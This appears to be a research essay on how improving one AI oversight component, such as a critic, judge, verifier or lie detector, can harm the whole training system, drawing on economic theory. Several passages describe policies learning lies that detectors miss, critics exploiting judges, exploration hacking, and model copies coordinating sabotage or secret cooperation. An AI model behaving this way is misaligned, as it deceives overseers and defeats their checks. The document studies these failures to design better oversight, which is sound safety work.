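Now suppose that, before they can agree, a perfectly accurate forecast announces whose crop the storm will destroy. The lucky farmer no longer has any reason to share. Judged before the forecast, each farmer's expected utility is

½√100 + ½√0 = 5

That is the utility of 25 units for certain, so each farmer would give up as much as half of the 50 units to prevent the announcement. Hirshleifer likewise concludes that a community of risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. The unlucky farmer would like to ignore the forecast, but doing so helps only if the lucky farmer ignores it too.

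A less accurate forecast does less harm. If it is right 70% of the time, the farmer it favours has a 70% chance of harvesting 100 units, and the two farmers can still insure each other at fair odds. The favoured farmer then gets 70 units for certain and the other gets 30.

| How often the forecast is right | Favoured farmer gets | Other farmer gets | Expected utility before the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
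| 50% (no information) | 50 | 50 | 7.07 |
| 70% | 70 | 30 | 6.92 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 6.32 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 5.00 |

The forecast does no harm if the farmers agree to share before it arrives, because each then gets 50 units however accurate it is. The example also assumes that the farmers can't use the forecast to produce more food. If a warned farmer could rescue more than about 17 units by harvesting early, both farmers would be better off with the perfect forecast, even without insurance. *The Two Faces of Information*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, analyses this trade-off. Public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but weakens their ability to insure one another, and the second effect can be larger.

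The farmers' situations also have to differ for a public announcement to do harm. In Hirshleifer's main numerical example, everyone owns the same claims to future corn, and an announcement changes prices but not what anyone consumes, so it neither helps nor harms anyone. One person who learns the outcome privately can still profit by trading with people who don't know it, raising their own expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. This profit comes at the others' expense, so people may spend real resources on learning something of no use to society.

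AI training loops rarely contain anything like insurance, so Hirshleifer's effect does not model them directly. But it proves that accuracy can do harm even without errors, limited capacity or reward hacking.

### Watching what an expert does

Information about a person can also change how that person behaves. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) studied an expert who wants to appear able. His example can be told as a story about a fund manager deciding whether to buy a stock that is equally likely to rise or fall. The manager should buy it only if it will rise. Half of managers are good and half are bad, and managers don't know which kind they are. A bad manager's hunch is no better than a coin toss. A good manager always recognizes a stock that will rise but can only guess about one that will fall.

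Managers who follow their hunches correctly call 75% of rising stocks and 50% of falling ones, or 62.5% overall. If investors see only whether a choice was right, each success improves the manager's reputation, so managers do best by following their hunches.

Suppose investors can also see whether the manager bought the stock. The table shows the probability they would give to the manager being good if they expected managers to follow their hunches.

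| Manager's choice | Stock rises | Stock falls |
|---|---|---|
| Bought | 67% | 50% |
| Did not buy | 0% | 50% |

Buying never looks worse than not buying and sometimes looks much better, so a manager whose hunch is negative will buy anyway. Investors then can't keep believing that managers follow their hunches. In equilibrium, all managers make the same choice regardless of their hunches. They are right half the time instead of 5/8 of the time, and investors learn nothing about which managers are good.

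This happens only when one choice is a much better sign of ability than the other. If good managers could also recognize at least 75% of falling stocks, following a hunch would remain an equilibrium. Seeing the choice would then help investors identify good managers without changing what managers do.

Prat also finds that managers are less likely to conform when investors can observe results, because a manager who ignores a correct hunch risks a visible failure. The more likely investors are to see results, the more safely they can watch choices as well. He therefore advises against publishing a decision before people can observe its consequences. Investors have to commit to not looking early, because once the manager has chosen, they would learn something by looking.

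As possible evidence, Prat cites a finding that US pension funds did worse than mutual funds. Pension fund investors discuss strategy with managers, while mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. The two kinds of fund differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence. A language model might have a similar incentive to conform if a judge that could not check its answers scored it on how competent its reasoning looked.

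### Measuring one task out of two

Prat's expert makes one decision, but most jobs involve several tasks, some easier to measure than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

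Suppose a worker does some of both tasks, but the employer can measure and reward only one. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus per unit of measured performance can be written as

best bonus = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + rσ²c)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. Each extra unit of measured effort displaces k units of unmeasured effort. In the denominator, σ² is the noise in the measurement, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and c is how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome.

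If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 3 and k is 0.5, each extra unit of test preparation adds 1 and displaces teaching worth 1.5. The numerator is −0.5, so the school should pay no bonus for high test scores and ideally should impose a small penalty for them. A more accurate test lowers σ², which appears only in the denominator, so it can't make a bonus useful if B₁, B₂ and k stay the same.

So the harm comes if the school responds to the better test by starting to pay for scores. The school can instead leave its pay scheme unchanged, and Blackwell's argument then applies, because teachers respond to the pay scheme and not to the test's accuracy.

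Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a worker who cares only about total effort, not how it is divided. Suppose a teacher on a fixed wage is willing to work 10 extra hours and split them as the school asks. If the value of this work is the square root of (hours on tested skills × hours on untested skills), an even split is worth 5. With even a small bonus for test scores, the teacher might work 12 extra hours but would spend them all on tested skills, so the work would be worth 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the work is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, a fixed wage is best, even for a worker who does not mind risk.

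The two tasks can also support each other, in which case k is negative and the best bonus is larger than it would be if the measured task were the only one. The opposite happened with Lai and colleagues' reward models, where rewarding only the verdicts made the reasons less sound.

When tasks compete for a worker's attention, an employer can also divide them between workers. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, one worker should get the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another should get the rest, with weaker incentives.

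### Fixing one of two distortions

Holmstrom and Milgrom describe their results as variations on the theme of second best, after the general theorem that the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in 1956. An ideal outcome usually requires several conditions to hold. If one of them can't hold, the best achievable outcome generally requires departing from the others too, so satisfying one more of them may make the outcome worse.

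Suppose a factory has no competitors and its production pollutes a river. Buyers will pay 100 for the first unit and 1 less for each unit after that. Each unit costs 20 to make and causes 40 in damage. The net benefit of Q units is their value to buyers minus production costs and damage. This equals 40Q − Q²/2, which is highest at 40 units.

| Situation | Output | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no pollution tax | 40 | 800 |
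| Competition, no pollution tax | 80 | 0 |
| Monopoly, pollution tax of 40 | 20 | 600 |
| Competition, pollution tax of 40 | 40 | 800 |

The monopolist restricts output to keep the price high, which happens to offset the overproduction caused by untaxed pollution. Introducing competition alone eliminates the benefit, and taxing pollution alone reduces it by a quarter. Making both changes brings the benefit back to 800.

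Exact cancellation is not necessary. Let x and y be the sizes of two distortions, and suppose the total loss is

x² + y² − 2gxy

where g measures how strongly they interact. The ideal is x = y = 0. If nothing can be done about x, the loss is lowest when y = gx, not when y = 0. With x stuck at 1 and g = 0.8, reducing y from 1 to 0 raises the loss from 0.4 to 1. If g is 0, the same repair lowers the loss from 2 to 1. When g is 1, the loss is (x − y)², as with a bias and a correction that offset each other.

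In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012), Lipsey summarizes the theorem as showing that the effect of any one change depends on its context. The theorem does not imply that repairs usually do harm. Lipsey was disputing the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's argument that policymakers who can't find the best overall combination should, under fairly general conditions, still fix whatever they can.

The loss formula gives Ng's position some support. If g is equally likely to be 0.8 or −0.8, the average loss is x² + y², which is lowest when y is 0. So removing a distortion is a sensible default when nothing is known about how it interacts with the others, but knowing the sign of the interaction makes a better choice possible.

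*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the theorem's mathematics from its economic interpretation and applies the theorem outside markets, to the choice of moral and political principles.

### When improvements carry through

In a supermodular game, the more the other players do, the more each player gains from doing a little more, so improvements spread. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) mentions railways and steel plants in a developing country as a likely example, because having more of either makes an addition to the other more valuable.

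If uᵢ is player i's payoff and xᵢ is how much that player does, the condition for smooth payoffs is

∂²uᵢ / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ≥ 0 for every other player j

If a player chooses several quantities, raising one of them must also not reduce the gain from raising another.

Suppose the railway company's best investment is x = t + 0.5y, where y is the steel company's investment and t reflects the quality of locomotives. The steel company's best investment is y = 1 + 0.5x. When t is 1, both companies invest 2. Now suppose better locomotives raise t to 1.3. If the steel company still invested 2, the railway company would invest 2.3. But the steel company responds by investing more, which encourages further railway investment, until the railway company invests 2.4 and the steel company invests 2.2.

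Milgrom and Roberts prove a general version of this result. If an improvement increases a player's gain from doing more, the equilibrium levels rise or stay the same for every player. When there are several equilibria, this applies to the highest and the lowest. Vives and Vravosinos (2024) add in *Strategic complementarity in games* that players who start at any old equilibrium and adjust step by step, including by following gradients, end up at an equilibrium at least as high.

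The direction of the first effect matters because a better tool can lower the gain from checking more. If a tool made the first hour of checking so productive that a second hour became pointless, the theorem would not predict more checking.

To show that players who do more are also better off, Milgrom and Roberts need the further assumption that each player benefits when the others do more. The railway and steel companies satisfy it. If each company's payoff is half the square of its best investment level, which is consistent with the numbers above, the railway company's payoff rises from 2 to 2.88 and the steel company's from 2 to 2.42.

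An arms race has the same structure, but an improvement for one side hurts the other. Suppose two countries choose weapons levels by the same two formulas, but each also loses 3 for every unit the other has. When better technology raises t for one country, both build more weapons. That country's payoff rises from −4 to −3.72, but its rival's falls from −4 to −4.78, so their combined payoff falls from −8 to −8.5.

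Even when each player benefits from the others' efforts, the best equilibrium usually falls short of what the players could achieve together, because each ignores the benefit to the others and so does too little.

Many AI training games can't satisfy the condition except in a trivial case. Suppose the solver in a debate earns r and the critic earns 1 − r. If the solver gains more from doing more when the critic does more, then the critic gains less from doing more when the solver does more, by the same amount. The two mixed second derivatives have opposite signs, so both can be non-negative only if they are zero. The same is true of the original GAN objective and of prover-estimator debate. Relabelling "more" as "less" for one player, a standard trick in two-player games, doesn't help because it reverses both signs.

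A generator rewarded for correct answers and a verifier rewarded for correct verdicts are not direct opponents, so they could be complements. But the verifier may gain less from checking carefully as the generator makes fewer mistakes. Similarly, if a judge checks less once a critic joins, the critic's work partly substitutes for checking the judge would have done.

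## What the cases share and how to analyse a design with several overseers

Five causes explain the harm in the nine cases, which range from pipelines to lie detectors. First, another part may react badly to the improvement, as when a judge does less checking because it has a critic. Second, the improvement may shrink the learning signal that another part needs. Third, it may remove an error that was offsetting another part's error. Fourth, it may make training unstable when several parts learn at once. Fifth, the component's score may measure the wrong thing, so that a higher score does not mean a more useful component.

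| Case | Main cause of harm | Second cause | Where better accuracy helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipelines | Wrong score: average error in disparity (the shift between the two camera images) gave too little weight to distant cars | Offsetting errors | Perfect distances greatly improved car detection |
| GANs | Lost signal: a near-perfect discriminator leaves almost no gradient | Instability: the two networks circle each other | A well-trained Wasserstein discriminator gives a more reliable gradient |
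| Actor-critic learning | Lost signal: a very strong prover scores every step near 0 | Wrong score: accurate values for training levels can encourage memorization | Less overestimation led to much better policies on most robots |
| Learned rewards | Lost signal: a reward model can rank answers correctly but score them almost alike | Wrong score: accuracy ignores the size of a lead and the reasons for it | Accuracy helps in long training and best-of-N selection |
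| Teachers, problem-setters and verifiers | Wrong score: a teacher's ability does not show what a small student can learn | Reaction: a policy exploited a fine-tuned verifier | An even more accurate verifier gave nearly correct rewards throughout |
| Debate critics | Reaction: the critic exploits the judge's bias towards long arguments | Lost signal: the critic wins almost every debate | A co-trained critic led to more correct facts than a frozen one |
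| Judges | Reaction: some judges check less once a critic joins | Lost signal: some trained judges gave agents no reason to name the true class | Critics with better judgment than the judge improved its verdicts |
| Prover-estimator debate | Instability: no practical training method is known to reach the equilibrium | Lost signal: the reward for a right answer shrinks in long debates | In theory, a better estimator strengthens that reward |
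| Lie detectors | Reaction: the policy learns lies that the detector misses | Wrong score: the catch rate on stored lies differs from the rate on new ones | Policies became mostly honest when detectors caught over 80% of lies |

Offsetting errors are not the main cause in any of the nine cases, though they may be the most familiar explanation. They do occur in one example from Nushi and colleagues, where the captioning system's word detector wrongly listed "computer" for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the sentence-writing component gave a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead.

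The evidence is strongest for GANs, where theorems and experiments agree, and much weaker for the two debate designs. Critics overwhelmed the judge in preliminary runs, but no controlled experiment has shown that a more truthful critic produces a worse solver. No one has trained a prover against an estimator good enough to test the theory.

The remedy depends on the cause. Retraining the other parts can fix offsetting errors. A lost signal may require a different objective, or a prover only somewhat stronger than the policy. If a policy exploits its scorer, a slightly better scorer may not be enough. Penalties and slower updates can stabilize training. A misleading component score needs to be replaced.

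### The total effect of an improvement

Let q be the quality of one component and W the system outcome. Let x₁, x₂ and so on describe the other parts, for example how carefully a judge checks answers. The chain rule of calculus gives

dW/dq = ∂W/∂q + Σᵢ (∂W/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dq)

The term ∂W/∂q is the direct effect of the improvement with everything else held fixed. For each other part, ∂W/∂xᵢ is its effect on the outcome, and dxᵢ/dq is how much it changes in response to the improvement.

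Suppose a critic and a judge screen answers before anyone uses them, and each catches some wrong answers independently of the other. W is the share of wrong answers that at least one of them catches.

| Critic catches | Judge catches by its own checking | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 60% | 60% | 84% |
| 60% | 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 45% | 78% |

If the judge carries on as before, improving the critic raises W by 4 points. If the judge relaxes and its own catch rate falls to 45%, W falls by 2 points. At the starting values, the direct effect is 0.4 and the judge's effect on W is 0.5, so

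dW/dq = 0.4 + 0.5 × (judge's response)

The total is negative if the judge's catch rate falls by more than 0.8 points for each point the critic gains.

Overseers used only in training have no direct effect on the trained policy's answers. For them ∂W/∂q is 0, and q affects W only through how the policy responds. This is why developers can learn little about a training loop from a component's score.

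A frozen part's behaviour can also change, because its inputs change. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs without a critic, the frozen judge's written verdicts shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial as the solver changed.

The other parts' responses matter less when those parts are already optimized for the system outcome, W. If xᵢ maximizes W, then ∂W/∂xᵢ is 0, and a small change in xᵢ makes almost no difference to W. This does not apply to a solver that maximizes a judge's reward, because more reward can mean less accuracy.

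The five causes correspond to different parts of the formula. Offsetting errors make the direct effect negative. A judge that checks less and a policy that learns less because its signal has shrunk each make a response term negative. When training is unstable, dxᵢ/dq has no settled value. If the component score measures the wrong thing, a higher score is not an increase in the q that matters.

### Where the formula fails

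The formula is exact only for very small changes. In the screening example, it implies that an 8-point fall in the judge's catch rate would cancel a 10-point gain by the critic, but it would actually take a 10-point fall. Sudden jumps are a bigger problem, because a slope measured on one side of a jump would not predict it. In the lie-detector experiments, a modest change in the reward model accompanied a large jump in lying.

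The formula also assumes that the parts settle at a stable equilibrium. Suppose part 1 changes by a for each unit of change in part 2, and part 2 changes by b for each unit of change in part 1. If an improvement initially pushes part 1 by s, its final change should be

s / (1 − ab)

With a and b both at 0.5, this is 1.33s. With a = 1.5 and b = −1, it is 0.4s, but if the parts take turns adjusting, they never reach that value. Part 1's successive changes from its starting point are s, −0.5s, 1.75s and −1.63s, and the swings keep growing. If there are several equilibria, a small improvement can also move training from one to another.

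A single number rarely captures a component's quality. Two upgrades can raise its accuracy equally but affect W differently because they correct different errors. Whether an upgrade helps can also depend on when training stops, since a reward model that speeds up learning at first may lead to a worse policy in the end.

### Tests on a real system

A developer can estimate the possible benefit of improving a part by replacing its output with ground truth. Nushi and colleagues tested the captioning system this way. The system's designers had expected improving the word detector to matter more than improving the component that picks the best sentence, but the opposite was true. The researchers also recommend correcting several components together, because two faulty parts may each hide the benefit of repairing the other.

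Their method does not retrain the other parts or cover loops. In a training loop, the developer would retrain everything that learns from the replaced part. For example, when Kenton and colleagues replaced the judge with an answer checker, the solver's peak accuracy rose by about 5 points, which suggests that a better judge could add at most about that much. This limit is approximate, partly because training on ground truth produced a much larger gap between rewards on training problems and rewards on new ones.

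A system can pass this test and still get worse when a component is only partly improved. In the driving system, perfect distances raised one detector's pedestrian score from 34.42 to 55.19, but Wu and colleagues' actual upgrade lowered it. So the developer also needs to test the planned upgrade and versions that correct only some of the component's errors.

Varying two parts on a grid reveals interactions that changing one part at a time can miss. The invented figures below show a solver's accuracy after training with each combination of critic and judge.

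| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Weak critic | 70% | 76% |
| Strong critic | 66% | 81% |

Upgrading the critic adds 5 points when the judge is strong. But a developer who starts with a weak critic and a weak judge, and upgrades only the critic, would conclude that strong critics do harm.

Arcadia Alignment built a grid of this kind without training any models. If a solver writes N answers and the judge ranks them, with rank N the best, then the chance that best-of-n selection picks the answer with rank k is

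(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

If the n answers are drawn with replacement from 50 stored answers, the top one has a 2% chance of selection when n = 1 and an 18% chance when n = 10. The researchers could therefore simulate solvers and critics of many strengths from one set of answers and critiques. With rebuttals included, generating the set still took about 52,500 model calls per question and cost about $500.

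On programming problems without a rebuttal, strengthening the critic had a noisy or negative effect. With a rebuttal, a stronger critic seemed to help when the solver was also strong, but the difference was within the margin of error. Estimates were also noisier at stronger settings because they relied on fewer of the stored answers.

Playing early versions of one part against late versions of another shows whether they are still learning. A steady win rate between current versions could mean that neither is learning, that both are improving equally fast, or that they are cycling through the same strategies. Kenton and colleagues tested solvers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The solver improved for roughly the first 40% of training and the critic for roughly the first 25%, with no clear cycling. But they only compared versions at most 5% of the training run apart,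 so they could have missed slower cycles. The judge also decided who won, so a higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean better mathematics.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* proposes a related test for exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a rewarding strategy so that training will not reinforce it. Developers would freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward does not fall much, the sketch counts this as evidence that the frozen debater was not exploration hacking.

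Before using debate, developers can check whether the critic recognizes correct answers better than the judge does, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Checking that a model judges solutions better than it writes them is not enough, because this was true in all five of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, including the two where debate did not help. In the other three, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower with debate than with consultancy, while the share of right answers it rejected barely changed.

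A developer can test whether the judge verifies claims by adding objections known to be false and counting how many the judge accepts. The test has to use the judge that will set the rewards, because judges differ. Adding more judges may not help. In Carro and colleagues' study, weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining AI judges significantly improved on their initial answers. When panels of similar AI judges deliberated, minorities that were initially right gave up their answers more often than minorities that were initially wrong corrected theirs.

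The final measurement should be of the policy people will use. Kenton and colleagues tracked the solver's reward, the judge's performance and the solver's accuracy separately throughout training. They suggest that how quickly a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start. A single test before training cannot measure that deterioration. Cundy and Gleave measured the final policies' honesty with GPT-4o instead of their lie detector. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

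### A design with a solver, a critic, a judge and a lie detector

Suppose a developer trains a solver to write programs and report any faults it knows about. A critic can object in up to 150 words, and a frozen judge sets the reward after reading the answer and the objection. A lie detector checks each answer using activations from a frozen copy of the starting model. Any answer it flags gets a reward of −1, whatever the judge decides. The developer is considering replacing a detector that catches 80% of lies with one that catches 90%.

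After training, people will use the solver alone, so the upgrade can help only by changing what the solver learns. The solver might become more honest, or it might switch to lies the new detector still misses. If the judge can see the detector's flags, it may check unflagged answers less carefully. The critic may also stop looking for lies the detector catches, since exposing them would no longer affect the solver's reward.

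The developer also needs to know how many lies get past both the detector and the judge. Suppose that, in a sample of 1,000 lies, the new detector misses 100 and the judge, with the critic's help, misses 200. About 20 lies pass both if the misses are independent, and 100 do if the judge also misses every lie the detector misses. A solver under training may learn to tell the kinds of lies that pass both, so even if the misses are independent in the sample, more than 2% of its lies may succeed.

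| Test | What the developer does | What would count against the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Check before use | Compares critic and judge on labelled answers, adds false objections, and shows the judge the flags in half of the trials | The critic is no better than the judge, the judge accepts most false objections, or it misses more errors when it can see the flags |
| Replacement | Replaces the detector with true labels and retrains | The solver lies as often as before |
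| Grid | Trains a solver with each combination of three detectors and three critics | With the planned critic, the better detector gives a less honest or less accurate solver |
| Early and late versions | Plays late solvers against early critics and runs the detector on late solvers' lies | Late solvers lose to early critics they used to beat, or the detector catches far fewer new lies than stored ones |
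| Final policy | Checks the solver's programs against known answers and has people search its reports for lies | Reward rises while accuracy or honesty falls |

A bad result in the check before use would mainly be evidence against the debate part of the design, but it would also mean that the solver's honesty depends more on the detector. If even true labels do not make the solver more honest, a better detector is probably not worth building.

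The grid is the most demanding test, with nine training runs before the developer repeats any to measure chance variation. It also needs many test questions. If a solver is right about 75% of the time, the difference between two runs tested on 1,000 questions each has a standard error of about 1.9 points. That is almost as large as the 2-point gain from adding a critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Cutting the standard error to 1 point would take about 3,750 questions per run.

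### Proofs about combining safe parts

Some researchers have tried to prove when safe parts make a safe whole. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes an AI system by its capabilities and by rules stating which capabilities together produce another. A set of capabilities is safe if applying the rules repeatedly never produces a forbidden capability.

Spera's main theorem says that two safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe together. The proof needs only three capabilities. For example, one agent can read confidential files but not send messages, and another can send messages but not read the files. Neither can leak the files alone, but together they can. Spera acknowledges that researchers in logic and computer security already knew this. In 900 records of AI agents using several tools, he found that 42.6% contained a step that required two or more capabilities at once. These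 were ordinary tasks, so the figure measures how common such dependencies are, not how often they cause harm.

The theorem covers fixed capabilities, not parts that learn, respond to incentives or become more accurate. Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set is safe, so adding a capability can never make an unsafe set safe. But an overseer is supposed to make an unsafe system safe by stopping other parts from doing something they could otherwise do. The framework can therefore help developers decide which tools to keep apart, but it can't show whether a critic or a lie detector makes a system safer.

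*MedForge-RSI* (2026) reports a practical example of safe changes combining badly. Its system detects faked medical images and keeps revising itself after deployment. In one run, it accepted seven changes at once, each safe on its own. The balance between its two kinds of error then reversed, so that it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes. Ten more rounds of revision did not restore the earlier balance.

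### A safety case for debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* deals with a system that learns. It imagines an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the results. To argue that the agent is safe, the developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, at which neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy.
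2. At such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps its error rate low during use.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

These claims also assume, for instance, that the models do not avoid strategies that earn reward, that arguments with undetectable flaws do not win, and that human judgments contain little systematic error. If four such assumptions each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all four held would be about 66%.

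Real assumptions also interact, and satisfying one more of them can make things worse. According to the sketch, more exploration does not necessarily improve outcomes if the reward is bad. A model that tries every rewarding strategy will also find the ones that exploit human mistakes. In the lie-detector experiments, the training method that explored more produced the most deceptive policies when the detector was weak.

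The claim about tolerable errors depends on how the errors are distributed as well as on their average rate. Suppose the agent takes 100 actions per run, gets 1% of them wrong, and needs five bad actions to sabotage a study. If errors are independent, about 0.3% of runs contain at least five. If all the errors fall in one run out of 100, the average error rate is the same, but sabotage is possible in 1% of runs. The sketch proposes resetting the agent's computing environment between runs to limit coordination of errors across them, but says that copies of the same model might still coordinate.

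The design also includes a second copy of the model that advises researchers but cannot run code. Even with a safety case for each copy, the developer would still have to show that using the two together adds no risk, for example from secret cooperation.

The sketch concludes that its argument is not strong with current techniques. It is still useful for analysing designs because it makes the developer state which assumptions must all hold at once. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases in general for focusing on justifying a system after development, whereas established safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life. Using them during development matters for designs with several overseers because a developer who finds a bad interaction early can still change which parts learn together.

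### Is it enough to measure the whole system?

One objection to this analysis is that developers could simply measure the system's outcome. If they can train several versions and test each against ground truth, they can choose the best one without knowing why it performs best. A total-effect formula cannot improve on a good direct measurement of that effect. Several of the tests above already measure the whole system, and Wu and colleagues discovered through such a measurement that their upgrade did harm.

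The objection is right when ground truth is available and training takes little compute. But four components with three versions each give 81 combinations, so developers with large models need some way to decide which to try. They also can't tell from a poor result which part to change.

A bigger problem is that we lack ground truth where oversight matters most. Kenton and colleagues could see when their solver's accuracy peaked only because they knew the answers to the mathematics problems. In the debate safety case, developers cannot check the agent's answers directly, so they have to argue that debate gives nearly the same answers as an ideal process that would take too many resources to run.

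Component analysis does not remove this difficulty. Testing whether a critic is better than a judge also requires labelled answers, and a result from programming may not carry over to research advice. Elasky and colleagues call such transfer a hypothesis they have not tested.

But some component tests need no answer key for the task itself. Playing early versions against late ones can reveal cycling on any kind of question. A developer can also give the judge an objection containing an invented quotation from the solution. The developer knows the quotation is false even if nobody knows whether the solution is right, and a judge that accepts the quotation has not checked it against the solution.
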